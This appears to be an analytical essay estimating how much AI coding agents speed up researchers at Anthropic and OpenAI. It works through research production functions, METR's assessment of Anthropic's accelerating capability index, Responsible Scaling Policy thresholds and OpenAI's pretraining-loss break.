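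AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa modeled this too, assuming a 27× speedup on low-stakes code and a 3× speedup on the rest. The estimated uplift fell to between 2.33× and 2.66×, depending on how much low-stakes code researchers wrote before AI.

### Whether the new code is worth as much as the old

All of these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and that the same job takes no more lines. Kwa recognizes that this is the weakest part of the argument. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use it. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4×, and the model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84× to 2.08×.

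Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than that. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and output per person more than tripled in the next two quarters, although the newer models did not seem much more verbose. This is a reasonable argument about style, but it is less convincing if, as Kwa mentions could happen, researchers with very fast agents stop reading the code and so don't notice that it is bloated.

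People also write more code that hardly matters. METR staff built a tool to visualize how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redid a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. Kwa argues that such code can't be worthless. If an agent lets someone write it 25 times as fast, and they choose to spend an hour on it instead of on core code, that hour's output should be worth at least as much as an hour of core code, so each line is worth at least 4% of a normal line. But this assumes that people spend their time well. Coding with agents can be fun, and the developers in METR's trial kept using AI when it slowed them down.

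Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's developer trials, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very low value. That would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, and Rush thought the argument would then fail. Rush also thought that Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric and too easily dismissed questions about which employees it covers. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics but no second person did, although the values in the table do follow from the formulas.

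The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI matters as much as the quality of the code. Kwa used one half because that was about the median guess among the people Kwa asked. The simple formula gives these uplifts for other shares.

| Real increase in code | Coding took a quarter of the time | A third | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× (every line counts fully) | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.8× |
| 4.4× (adjusted for wordier code) | 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.1× |
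| 2.5× (Rush's adjustment) | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.6× |

Even if every line of code counts fully, the uplift exceeds 2× only if researchers spent more than a third of their time on code before AI. If they spent half their time on it, Rush's adjustment gives almost the same uplift as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55×. The code count therefore cannot settle the dispute between Kwa and Greenblatt. To narrow the range, Anthropic would need to publish how its researchers divided their time before AI and how much of today's code is useful.

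The real figure could also be higher than the table suggests, because AI helps with more than code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83× would become 3.2×. Kwa considers 2.5× a reasonable central estimate of the uplift from coding agents. That seems somewhat high because it makes little allowance for both wordy code and low-value code, but an uplift well above Greenblatt's April guess is plausible for the summer.

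Kwa's estimate and Anthropic's claim of less than a doubling in overall progress can both be true. Kwa estimated how much coding agents help researchers, but the pace of progress also depends on the compute available to test their ideas. Kwa guesses that researcher uplift would have to reach about 3.5× to double the pace of research.

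## How research labor combines with experiment compute

Researchers can rarely predict whether a change to a model will help, so they test it by training one small model with the change and one without. If the changed model does better, they repeat the comparison at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Each run occupies chips for hours or weeks. Even a laboratory whose agents write code in seconds has to wait for the results, and its chips limit how many experiments it can run at once.

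In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers expected that the time experiments take would limit progress even if AI supplied abundant labor. They also thought this labor could get much more out of the same chips by removing subtle bugs, stopping hopeless runs early, testing ideas at smaller scale and choosing better experiments. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very unsure.

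### The research production function

Economists describe this with an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

S' = S^(1−b) × (L^a × K^(1−a))^c

S is the level of software, or how much capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of compute. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure S rose about 2.5× a year. S' is how fast S is rising at a given moment, so S'/S is the rate of software progress.

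L is research labor, human and AI together, and K is experiment compute. The exponent a is the weight of labor and lies between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is research effort, which doubles if labor and compute both double.

The exponent c gives the returns to effort. If c is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of discovery, and if c is 0.8, it multiplies the rate by 1.74. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* why c may be below 1. A second research team that does the same work as the first makes the same discovery again, which adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods.

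The exponent b represents diminishing returns to research. If b is 0, constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If b and c are both 1, each doubling of S doubles the effort needed for the next 1% improvement. Thomas Kwa used this equation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), with educated guesses of 0.8 to 1 for c and 0.3 to 1 for b. In Kwa's simulations, b was one of the two quantities that most affected when AI takes over nearly all AI research.

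The parameters b and c are hard to estimate separately, but their ratio is easier. When software progress is steady, growing effort must offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so c/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take software and effort to both grow about 3× a year, which makes the ratio 1. They also list other estimates of software progress, from 1.5× a year for small pretrained models to 10× for all methods combined. If software improves 10× a year and effort still grows 3×, the ratio is about 2.1.

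The ratio also depends on what counts as effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* counts only human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster than their number has grown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also counts compute, with a weight of two-thirds, and gets a ratio of about 0.96. Labor has the other third of the weight, so growth in labor alone gets about a third of that return.

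### How much weight labor has

In an appendix to the April post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt gives labor a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. With these weights, a laboratory whose staff work four times as fast makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast, and one that loses nine-tenths of its experiment compute slows down by a factor of 2.8. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, so the overall progress speedup from a researcher uplift U is

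progress speedup = 2/3 × U^0.55 + 1/3

Greenblatt considers labor weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The choice matters a great deal.

| Weight of labor | Progress speedup from a 4× uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 39× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 21× |
| 0.5 | 1.7× | 6.3× |
| 0.55 | 1.8× | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 3.7× |

Company spending suggests that the upper rows are more realistic. If a laboratory divides its money so that the last dollar buys as much progress whether it goes to labor or compute, the share it spends on labor equals labor's weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Anthropic's personnel costs were 26% of its combined spending on staff and compute in the first half of 2026, although those figures include sales staff and the chips used to serve customers.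 Kwa assumed a labor weight between 0.12 and 0.35.

Spending may understate the weight of labor, because a company can usually buy more chips but often can't find more first-rate researchers at any reasonable salary. Researchers' judgments about what they would do with fewer chips avoid that problem, but they are guesses. A labor weight between a third and a half seems to fit both kinds of evidence better than Greenblatt's 0.55, though not by enough to rule 0.55 out.

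The table may also explain Anthropic's April claim that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40×. The formula gives that figure for a labor weight of a quarter, and a company that took the weight from its own budget would get about the same result. Anthropic has not published its calculation, so the match could be a coincidence.

### How easily labor replaces compute

Multiplying powers of L and K builds in an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and experiment compute. The more general formula for research effort is

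effort = [a × L^r + (1−a) × K^r]^(1/r)

where r = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. Labor and compute are called complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. With a at 0.55 and compute unchanged, more labor raises research effort as follows.

| Elasticity | 10× the labor | 100× the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 0.87 | 3.2× | 8.5× | about 200× |
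| 1 | 3.5× | 13× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.8× | 35× | no limit |

The value 0.87 corresponds to the AI Futures Project's median estimate. Kwa defends using 1 instead, arguing that the choice makes little difference because the ratio of labor to compute will change only by a factor of 10 to 100 in the period that matters. The table supports this for a factor of 10, but at a factor of 100 the result differs by half.

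The debate over whether software could improve explosively has centered on a possible ceiling on research effort. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculated how fast software progress could go at a given elasticity if labor were unlimited, giving labor and compute equal weight. An elasticity of about 0.7, which Epoch AI had used, limits progress to 6 times today's pace. By Davidson's reading, economists' estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives limits from 2 to 100 times today's pace. The limit is therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, and the economists were not studying AI research at frontier laboratories.

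*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, a study from 2022, assumed an elasticity of 1 and then checked how its results would change with other values. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the laboratories' own choices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labor with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, so the strength of the response reveals the elasticity. They ran the regression

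ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r here is the price of compute. Their data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make them strong substitutes. But this estimate treats a chip-hour as equally useful for research in 2014 and 2024, although models grew enormously in between. They therefore ran another version that counts experiments near the size of the largest models, measured as research compute divided by the compute of a full training run. By that measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity can't be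 negative in this theory, so they read the estimate as zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without a matching increase in experiments.

The version with large experiments describes research more realistically, but its estimate is less reliable. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1:3 in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of large experiments in their data never changes, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also makes compute per employee a fixed fraction of training compute divided by headcount. Training compute is one of the variables used to predict compute per employee, so it is unsurprising that the regression accounts for 98% of the variation.

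Their other estimate has its own weaknesses. Companies may have bought more compute per employee because they became convinced that larger models work better, regardless of what chips cost. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate above 1 means labor and compute are substitutes, while one below 1 means they are complements. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the pair's findings as inconclusive.

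Greenblatt and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project instead use a thought experiment. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, they imagine a laboratory with the same compute as today's but fewer researchers and much less working time. They argue that anyone who expects that laboratory to make far less progress should expect one with many automated researchers to make far more. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can lose a lot of progress from having fewer researchers and still gain little from having more. At an elasticity of 1, a tenfold cut in labor slows research by a factor of 3.5, and a tenfold increase speeds it up by the same factor. At 0.5, the cut slows research by a factor of 6, while the increase only doubles its speed.

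A laboratory could measure the elasticity directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. This would be expensive with people and cheaper with AI agents. Managers could also estimate, at even lower cost, how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone does this, the best indirect evidence is that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time of the best human experts to reach the same results in TasteVal. Better judgment can replace some experiment compute, at least on small problems. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham said they did not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming.

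### A burst or a lasting acceleration

A one-time increase in labor can speed up research temporarily without raising its long-run pace. Suppose a laboratory's research effort has been roughly doubling each year, and its labor rises tenfold overnight and then resumes its old growth. With Greenblatt's weights, an elasticity of 1 and c equal to 1, the pace of software progress immediately rises to 3.5 times its old level. Because the laboratory then uses up the easier ideas sooner, each new improvement takes more effort, and the pace falls to 2.0 times the old one after six months, 1.5 times after a year and 1.2 times after two years. Eventually the laboratory returns to its old rate of progress, about 21 months ahead of where it would have been.

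These figures do not depend on b. If progress was steady before the jump, effort was growing just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and that balance determines how quickly the burst fades.

Lasting acceleration requires effort to keep growing faster than before. In the long run the growth rate of software is

growth of S = (c/b) × (a × growth of L + (1−a) × growth of K)

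with each growth rate expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. If labor grows 1.5× a year through hiring and compute grows 3×, research effort grows at 0.55 × ln 1.5 + 0.45 × ln 3 = 0.72. If labor instead grows 4.6× a year, like the world's capacity to run agents, effort grows at 0.55 × ln 4.6 + 0.45 × ln 3 = 1.33. Steady software progress is then about 1.9 times as fast. With larger training runs supplying a third of all progress at an unchanged rate, overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast.

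Software progress speeds up gradually after labor growth rises to 4.6×, reaching about 1.5 times its previous rate after one year and about 1.75 times after two. The final speedup also depends on the labor weight, ranging from 1.4 times at a weight of 0.3 to 2.3 times at 0.7.

The calculation treats adding more agents as equivalent to making researchers faster, although extra workers help less than extra speed. If doubling the number of workers, human or AI, helps only as much as making them 1.5 times as fast, then when the number of workers grows 4.6×, effective labor grows only 2.4×. Steady software progress is then 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9.

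### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

Researchers usually use this model to predict progress from labor, but in November Ajeya Cotra used it to work backward from progress. METR had estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Cotra calculated that, to have that effect, AI must be speeding up researchers by roughly 10×.

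Overall progress comes from both software and training compute, so if training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If software supplies two-thirds of progress, it has to improve (2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5 times as fast. If it supplies half, it has to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because of uncertainty about the speedup and AI's part in it. The arithmetic is correct, but the required software speedup is smaller if Anthropic's training runs were growing faster than before.

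Cotra then assumes that labor and experiment compute are about equally important. The labor speedup must then be the square of the software speedup, so a software speedup of 2× to 3× implies a labor speedup of 4× to 9×. This step depends most on the unsettled parts of the model. With Greenblatt's weights, a 2.5× software speedup requires a labor speedup of 5.3×, close to the middle of Cotra's range. With a labor weight of 0.3, it requires 21×. At an elasticity of 0.5, no labor speedup is enough, because even unlimited labor raises research effort only 2.2-fold. If AI labor did double Anthropic's overall progress, labor and experiment compute can't be such strong complements.

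Finally, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10× because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Cotra calls this very uncertain and does not show the calculation, but the model can be used to work one out. A laboratory that makes software progress at 2.5 times the old pace for six months gets through 15 months' worth of ideas, which puts it nine months ahead of schedule. Even progress at the old pace would now take the research effort it would normally have reached nine months later, and keeping up the faster pace takes 2.5 times that. If experiment compute stays on its old path, all the extra effort has to come from labor. The table shows the uplift required, using Greenblatt's weights, an elasticity of 1 and research effort that used to grow about 2× a year.

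| Overall progress speedup from AI | Uplift needed at the start | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 2.0× | 2.6× | 3.5× |
| 1.7× | 3.7× | 7.3× | 15× |
| 2× | 5.3× | 14× | 37× |
| 3× | 12× | 88× | 620× |

The model requires an uplift of 10×, Cotra's figure, about four months into a doubled pace. If AI had kept Anthropic's progress at twice the old rate for the whole year that METR examined, the uplift would have to be 37×, which nobody has claimed. So the doubling may be recent, AI may have caused only part of it, or ideas may be getting harder to find more slowly than the model assumes. Mowshowitz (2026), summarizing METR's report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns so far, though the redactions make that hard to check.

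The starting figure of 2× is also uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3× to 3× and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They convert this into an AI-driven pace of 1.7×. Starting from 1.7× instead of 2× cuts the uplift needed after six months in the table from 14× to 7.3×.

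Cotra notes that 10× agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12×. These reports are weak evidence of how large the uplift is, because staff put it at 4× in the spring, when Greenblatt put the true figure at about 1.55×. The growth in their estimates is more informative if they exaggerate by a constant factor. A threefold rise since the spring would bring Greenblatt's 1.55× to 4.7×, and the 2.5× that Kwa considered reasonable in July, in METR's calculation from merged code, to 7.5×.

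An uplift of 5× to 7.5× would be enough for the 1.7× pace if it had lasted no more than about six months. That is below Cotra's 10×, though Cotra says substantially less than 10× is plausible. The lower range seems more likely. Even then, researchers would get more than a month's work done in each working week.

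## Whether the pace of progress has left its earlier trend

The estimates of a 5× to 10× researcher uplift rest on METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. That finding compares two slopes, so it depends on the scale METR used and on the date it chose to separate the earlier period from the present one.

### Slopes, jumps and baselines

A laboratory's scores can leave their old path in two ways. The slope can steepen, as in

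y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ)

where y is the score, t is time, b is the old yearly gain, τ is the date of the change and d is the extra yearly gain after it. Or one unusually good model can lift the whole line by J points without changing its slope, as in

y = a + b·t + J, for every t after τ

A steeper slope is a trend break because it widens the gap from the old path every year, but a one-time jump is not, because the gap stays at J.

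The first models after a change usually fit both a one-time jump and a faster trend. Suppose scores were rising 15 points a year and a new model lands 6 points above the line. Scores could have jumped 6 points, or the slope could have doubled about five months earlier. Results from later models can distinguish the two, but each score has its own error. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses models' benchmark results to estimate one ability level for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, with an interval from 129.9 to 138.7. That interval is as wide as about seven months of progress at 15 points a year.

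The measured speedup depends on the baseline as well as the shape of the trend. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. By METR's dating, the faster pace was already under way a year before the AP story, so a comparison with that month would show hardly any speedup.

An industry-wide trend can also speed up without any company changing its pace. Suppose company A's best model scores 150 and gains 14 points a year, while company B's scores 145 and gains 20. B overtakes A after ten months, and from then on the industry's best score rises 20 points a year instead of 14. A similar effect partly explains the speedup in AI revenue that Todd found, since Anthropic's revenue grew about 10× a year and became a larger share of the total.

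In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether four measures of AI capability had accelerated. It fitted seven kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with one bend, a quadratic and an exponential. Another uses separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and all other models, which allows a jump and a change of slope at the same time.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore chose between them with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra numbers:

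BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, k is how many adjustable numbers the curve has, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the curve. The curve with the lowest BIC is preferred. A bend adds two adjustable numbers, its date and the new slope. With 13 models, the bent line has to cut RSS by about a third to be preferred, and with 50 models a cut of 14% is enough. A real but modest acceleration can easily fail this test when there are few models.

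### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, at a level equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

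Anthropic also gave METR measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company, and forecasts of how a future model would score. Mowshowitz quotes METR calling this access unprecedented, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

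METR published the assessment on November 5. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster, and the findings did depend on what was removed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

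Because of the redactions, outsiders have to trust METR on much of the case. That trust seems reasonable, because METR was free to say how much was missing and had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Even readers who could see all of it might therefore disagree.

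Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the baseline period. The judgment covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable answer. Lorica notes that the finding may not carry over to messier work.

### How the index gives 1.9×

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The later rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

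Anthropic had also run similar calculations. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, shows that the result depended heavily on where Anthropic split the series. With a split at Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a split at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

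The 4.28× figure is not credible because the later line covered only about two months and ended at Mythos, so a single strong model determined its slope. The earlier slope is almost the same in both versions because it is based on many more models. METR's version has the advantage of a full year of data after the break.

The index is also least precise at the top of the scale. Most of the benchmarks in the Mythos system card were below Mythos's level, so its score depended heavily on the few that were still hard for it. This problem grows as models improve, and the latest models determine the later slope.

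METR's estimate ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on its analysis choices, and it fell from 1.9× to 1.4× when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is only a correction and 1.4× is probably closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real capability and 1.9× is the better estimate.

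### A jump at Mythos

Mythos is the obvious candidate for a one-time jump, because it seems to be much larger than the Opus models. Anthropic calculated that Mythos scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier best models, which is about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos, scored only about one point above that line. Together, these results look more like the gain from one bigger model than a general speedup.

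Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, but argues that the internal models on METR's graph rule this out. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from the roughly 1.7× in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9×.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph to test a combination of a jump and a steeper slope. With a jump at Mythos, the slope afterward was 1.63 times the earlier one. dprkay also tried a version in which the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early internal Mythos, because researchers need time to learn a new model and models take time to train. In that version, the later slope was 1.69 times the earlier one.

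| Estimate for Anthropic's models | Later slope compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Mythos system card, split at Opus 4.5 | 1.86× |
| Mythos system card, split at Opus 4.6 | 4.28× |
| METR, slope change at October 2025 | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63× |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69× |

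The data from METR's year are barely enough to distinguish a steeper slope from a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. At 1.9 times its old rate of 15 points a year, Anthropic would gain 28.5 points in a year. If it instead gained 15 points a year for five months, jumped 6 points with Mythos, and then gained 24.5 points a year (1.63 times the old rate) for the remaining seven months, it would gain about 26.5 points. The 2-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

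The two accounts differ on the following year, when Anthropic would gain 28.5 points under one and 24.5 under the other. The jump from Mythos does not repeat unless Anthropic makes another leap in model size. Extrapolating from a 1.9× slope therefore assumes that the jump began a faster pace.

The internal models may also add less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Two of them share release dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points in score, so dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If that is right, each pair should count as roughly one observation.

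Claude models outside the Mythos class improved at 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 of the Mythos line. They can't keep that up, because they would soon overtake the larger models. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may have used Mythos to train its smaller models (distillation), which would let them catch up quickly for a while.

dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic has only recently reached a doubled pace, and that for much of 2026 the speedup was nearer 1.5×. Noise could also explain the whole pattern, in dprkay's view, given the size of the error bars. That seems too skeptical, since METR's interval excludes a constant slope and allowing for a jump still leaves a ratio above 1.6×. But METR's lowest alternative, 1.1×, is a reminder that the interval covers only one way of doing the analysis.

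### One break for each company

The industry-wide trend has already had a break of this size. In mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, the best ECI score from any developer began rising about twice as fast. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, showed that the change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024.

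Anthropic's slope doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist finds the same change in the ordinary ECI, without internal models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one doubling, about a year apart. Anthropic's slope was slightly higher than OpenAI's before the doublings, so it is also higher after them, and its models took the lead on the index. The industry's best score is not rising four times as fast as in early 2024, the rate that two doublings in a row would have produced.

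This history also helps explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4× when it includes every developer. The industry baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes a year of OpenAI's faster pace, so the later period looks less exceptional. Anthropic's acceleration can be real and still be partly catching up, and nostalgebraist suspects that it is the same speedup from reasoning models, reaching Anthropic later.

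### The threshold and "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, makes the pace of progress a formal trigger. Cotra quotes the version that took effect in July 2026, which sets two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to research. The second is that the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing research, not to extra compute or other inputs.

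The estimate in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report came close to this threshold. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below twofold ("not yet by a factor of 2"), as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two overall.

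METR read the private version during its eleven weeks and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that the acceleration was 1.97×. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. The public wording implied that the company had measured how far the acceleration was from two.

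The same day it released its assessment, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns how fast models are improving, and a company's progress can accelerate sharply while its current models are still fairly safe.

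Cotra's view that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold rests on METR's assessment, but the AECI figures alone are inconclusive. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is treated as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio has about a 40% chance of being above 2. The policy's baseline is also stricter than METR's, because it uses the fastest sustained rate of earlier progress rather than the average. If Anthropic's models once gained 17 points a year for a sustained period, the current rate of 29 would be only 1.7 times that.

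Two facts make it more likely that Anthropic had met the condition. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so the company could meet the condition before the doubling appears in the scores. METR also based its judgment of about 2× partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version. Anthropic was most likely at or very near the threshold by October, as its "may imminently meet" wording to investors also implies.

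### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Anthropic's index is based on benchmarks, which go out of date as models master them. Pretraining loss does not have that problem. A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, assigns a probability p to each token of a text it has never seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

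In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to these losses for METR. Log-perplexity fell 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity had been falling about 2% a year and is now falling about 14%.

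At those rates, OpenAI's base models improved more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to the break, and by about 0.12 from the break until Pachocki published.

A faster fall is surprising, because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown. In these laws the loss follows

loss = L₀ + A·C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L₀ is the part of the text that no model could predict, and α is a small positive number. Each doubling of compute removes a fixed share of whatever predictable loss remains, so the absolute improvement shrinks every time. To make the loss fall faster, a company needs either a much faster increase in compute or much better methods.

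According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that the loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, depending on how METR fits the trend. The exact multiple is uncertain partly because there are few models after the break, so each one has a large effect on the new slope. Even a factor of four would be a much larger break than the one in AECI.

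The baseline is the weak point in the case that progress has left its earlier trend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the earlier line was unusually flat because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud arrived almost exactly when METR's line bends.

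gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model, while the largest training runs usually take three to four. That leaves time for OpenAI to fix its pretraining problems, add two years of ordinary human research and train a few successively larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't insist on this account but calls it the null hypothesis that any other explanation has to beat.

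If gw is right, the loss should stop falling so fast once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The loss has fallen by about 0.19 in the four years since late 2022, or 0.047 a year. The pace since February is a bit over three times that average, and part of the excess makes up for the earlier stall. A few more large models would show whether the loss keeps falling this fast.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic provides a partial check, because its pretraining did not stall in the same way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve on December 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance.

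METR updated its November analysis after seeing the curve. It found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, Techkoll reported. METR thought this could be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The companies measure loss on different text, so each company's slope can be compared with its own past but not directly with the other's.

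This result supports gw's explanation for much of the 7×, since the company without a stall has the smaller break. But if Anthropic's loss really is falling faster, pretraining has accelerated somewhat at both companies, and a backlog at OpenAI can't explain the acceleration at Anthropic.

Kaplan warns that loss is an incomplete measure because it depends only on pretraining and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. When Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning, its models gained a great deal on the ECI while their loss barely changed.

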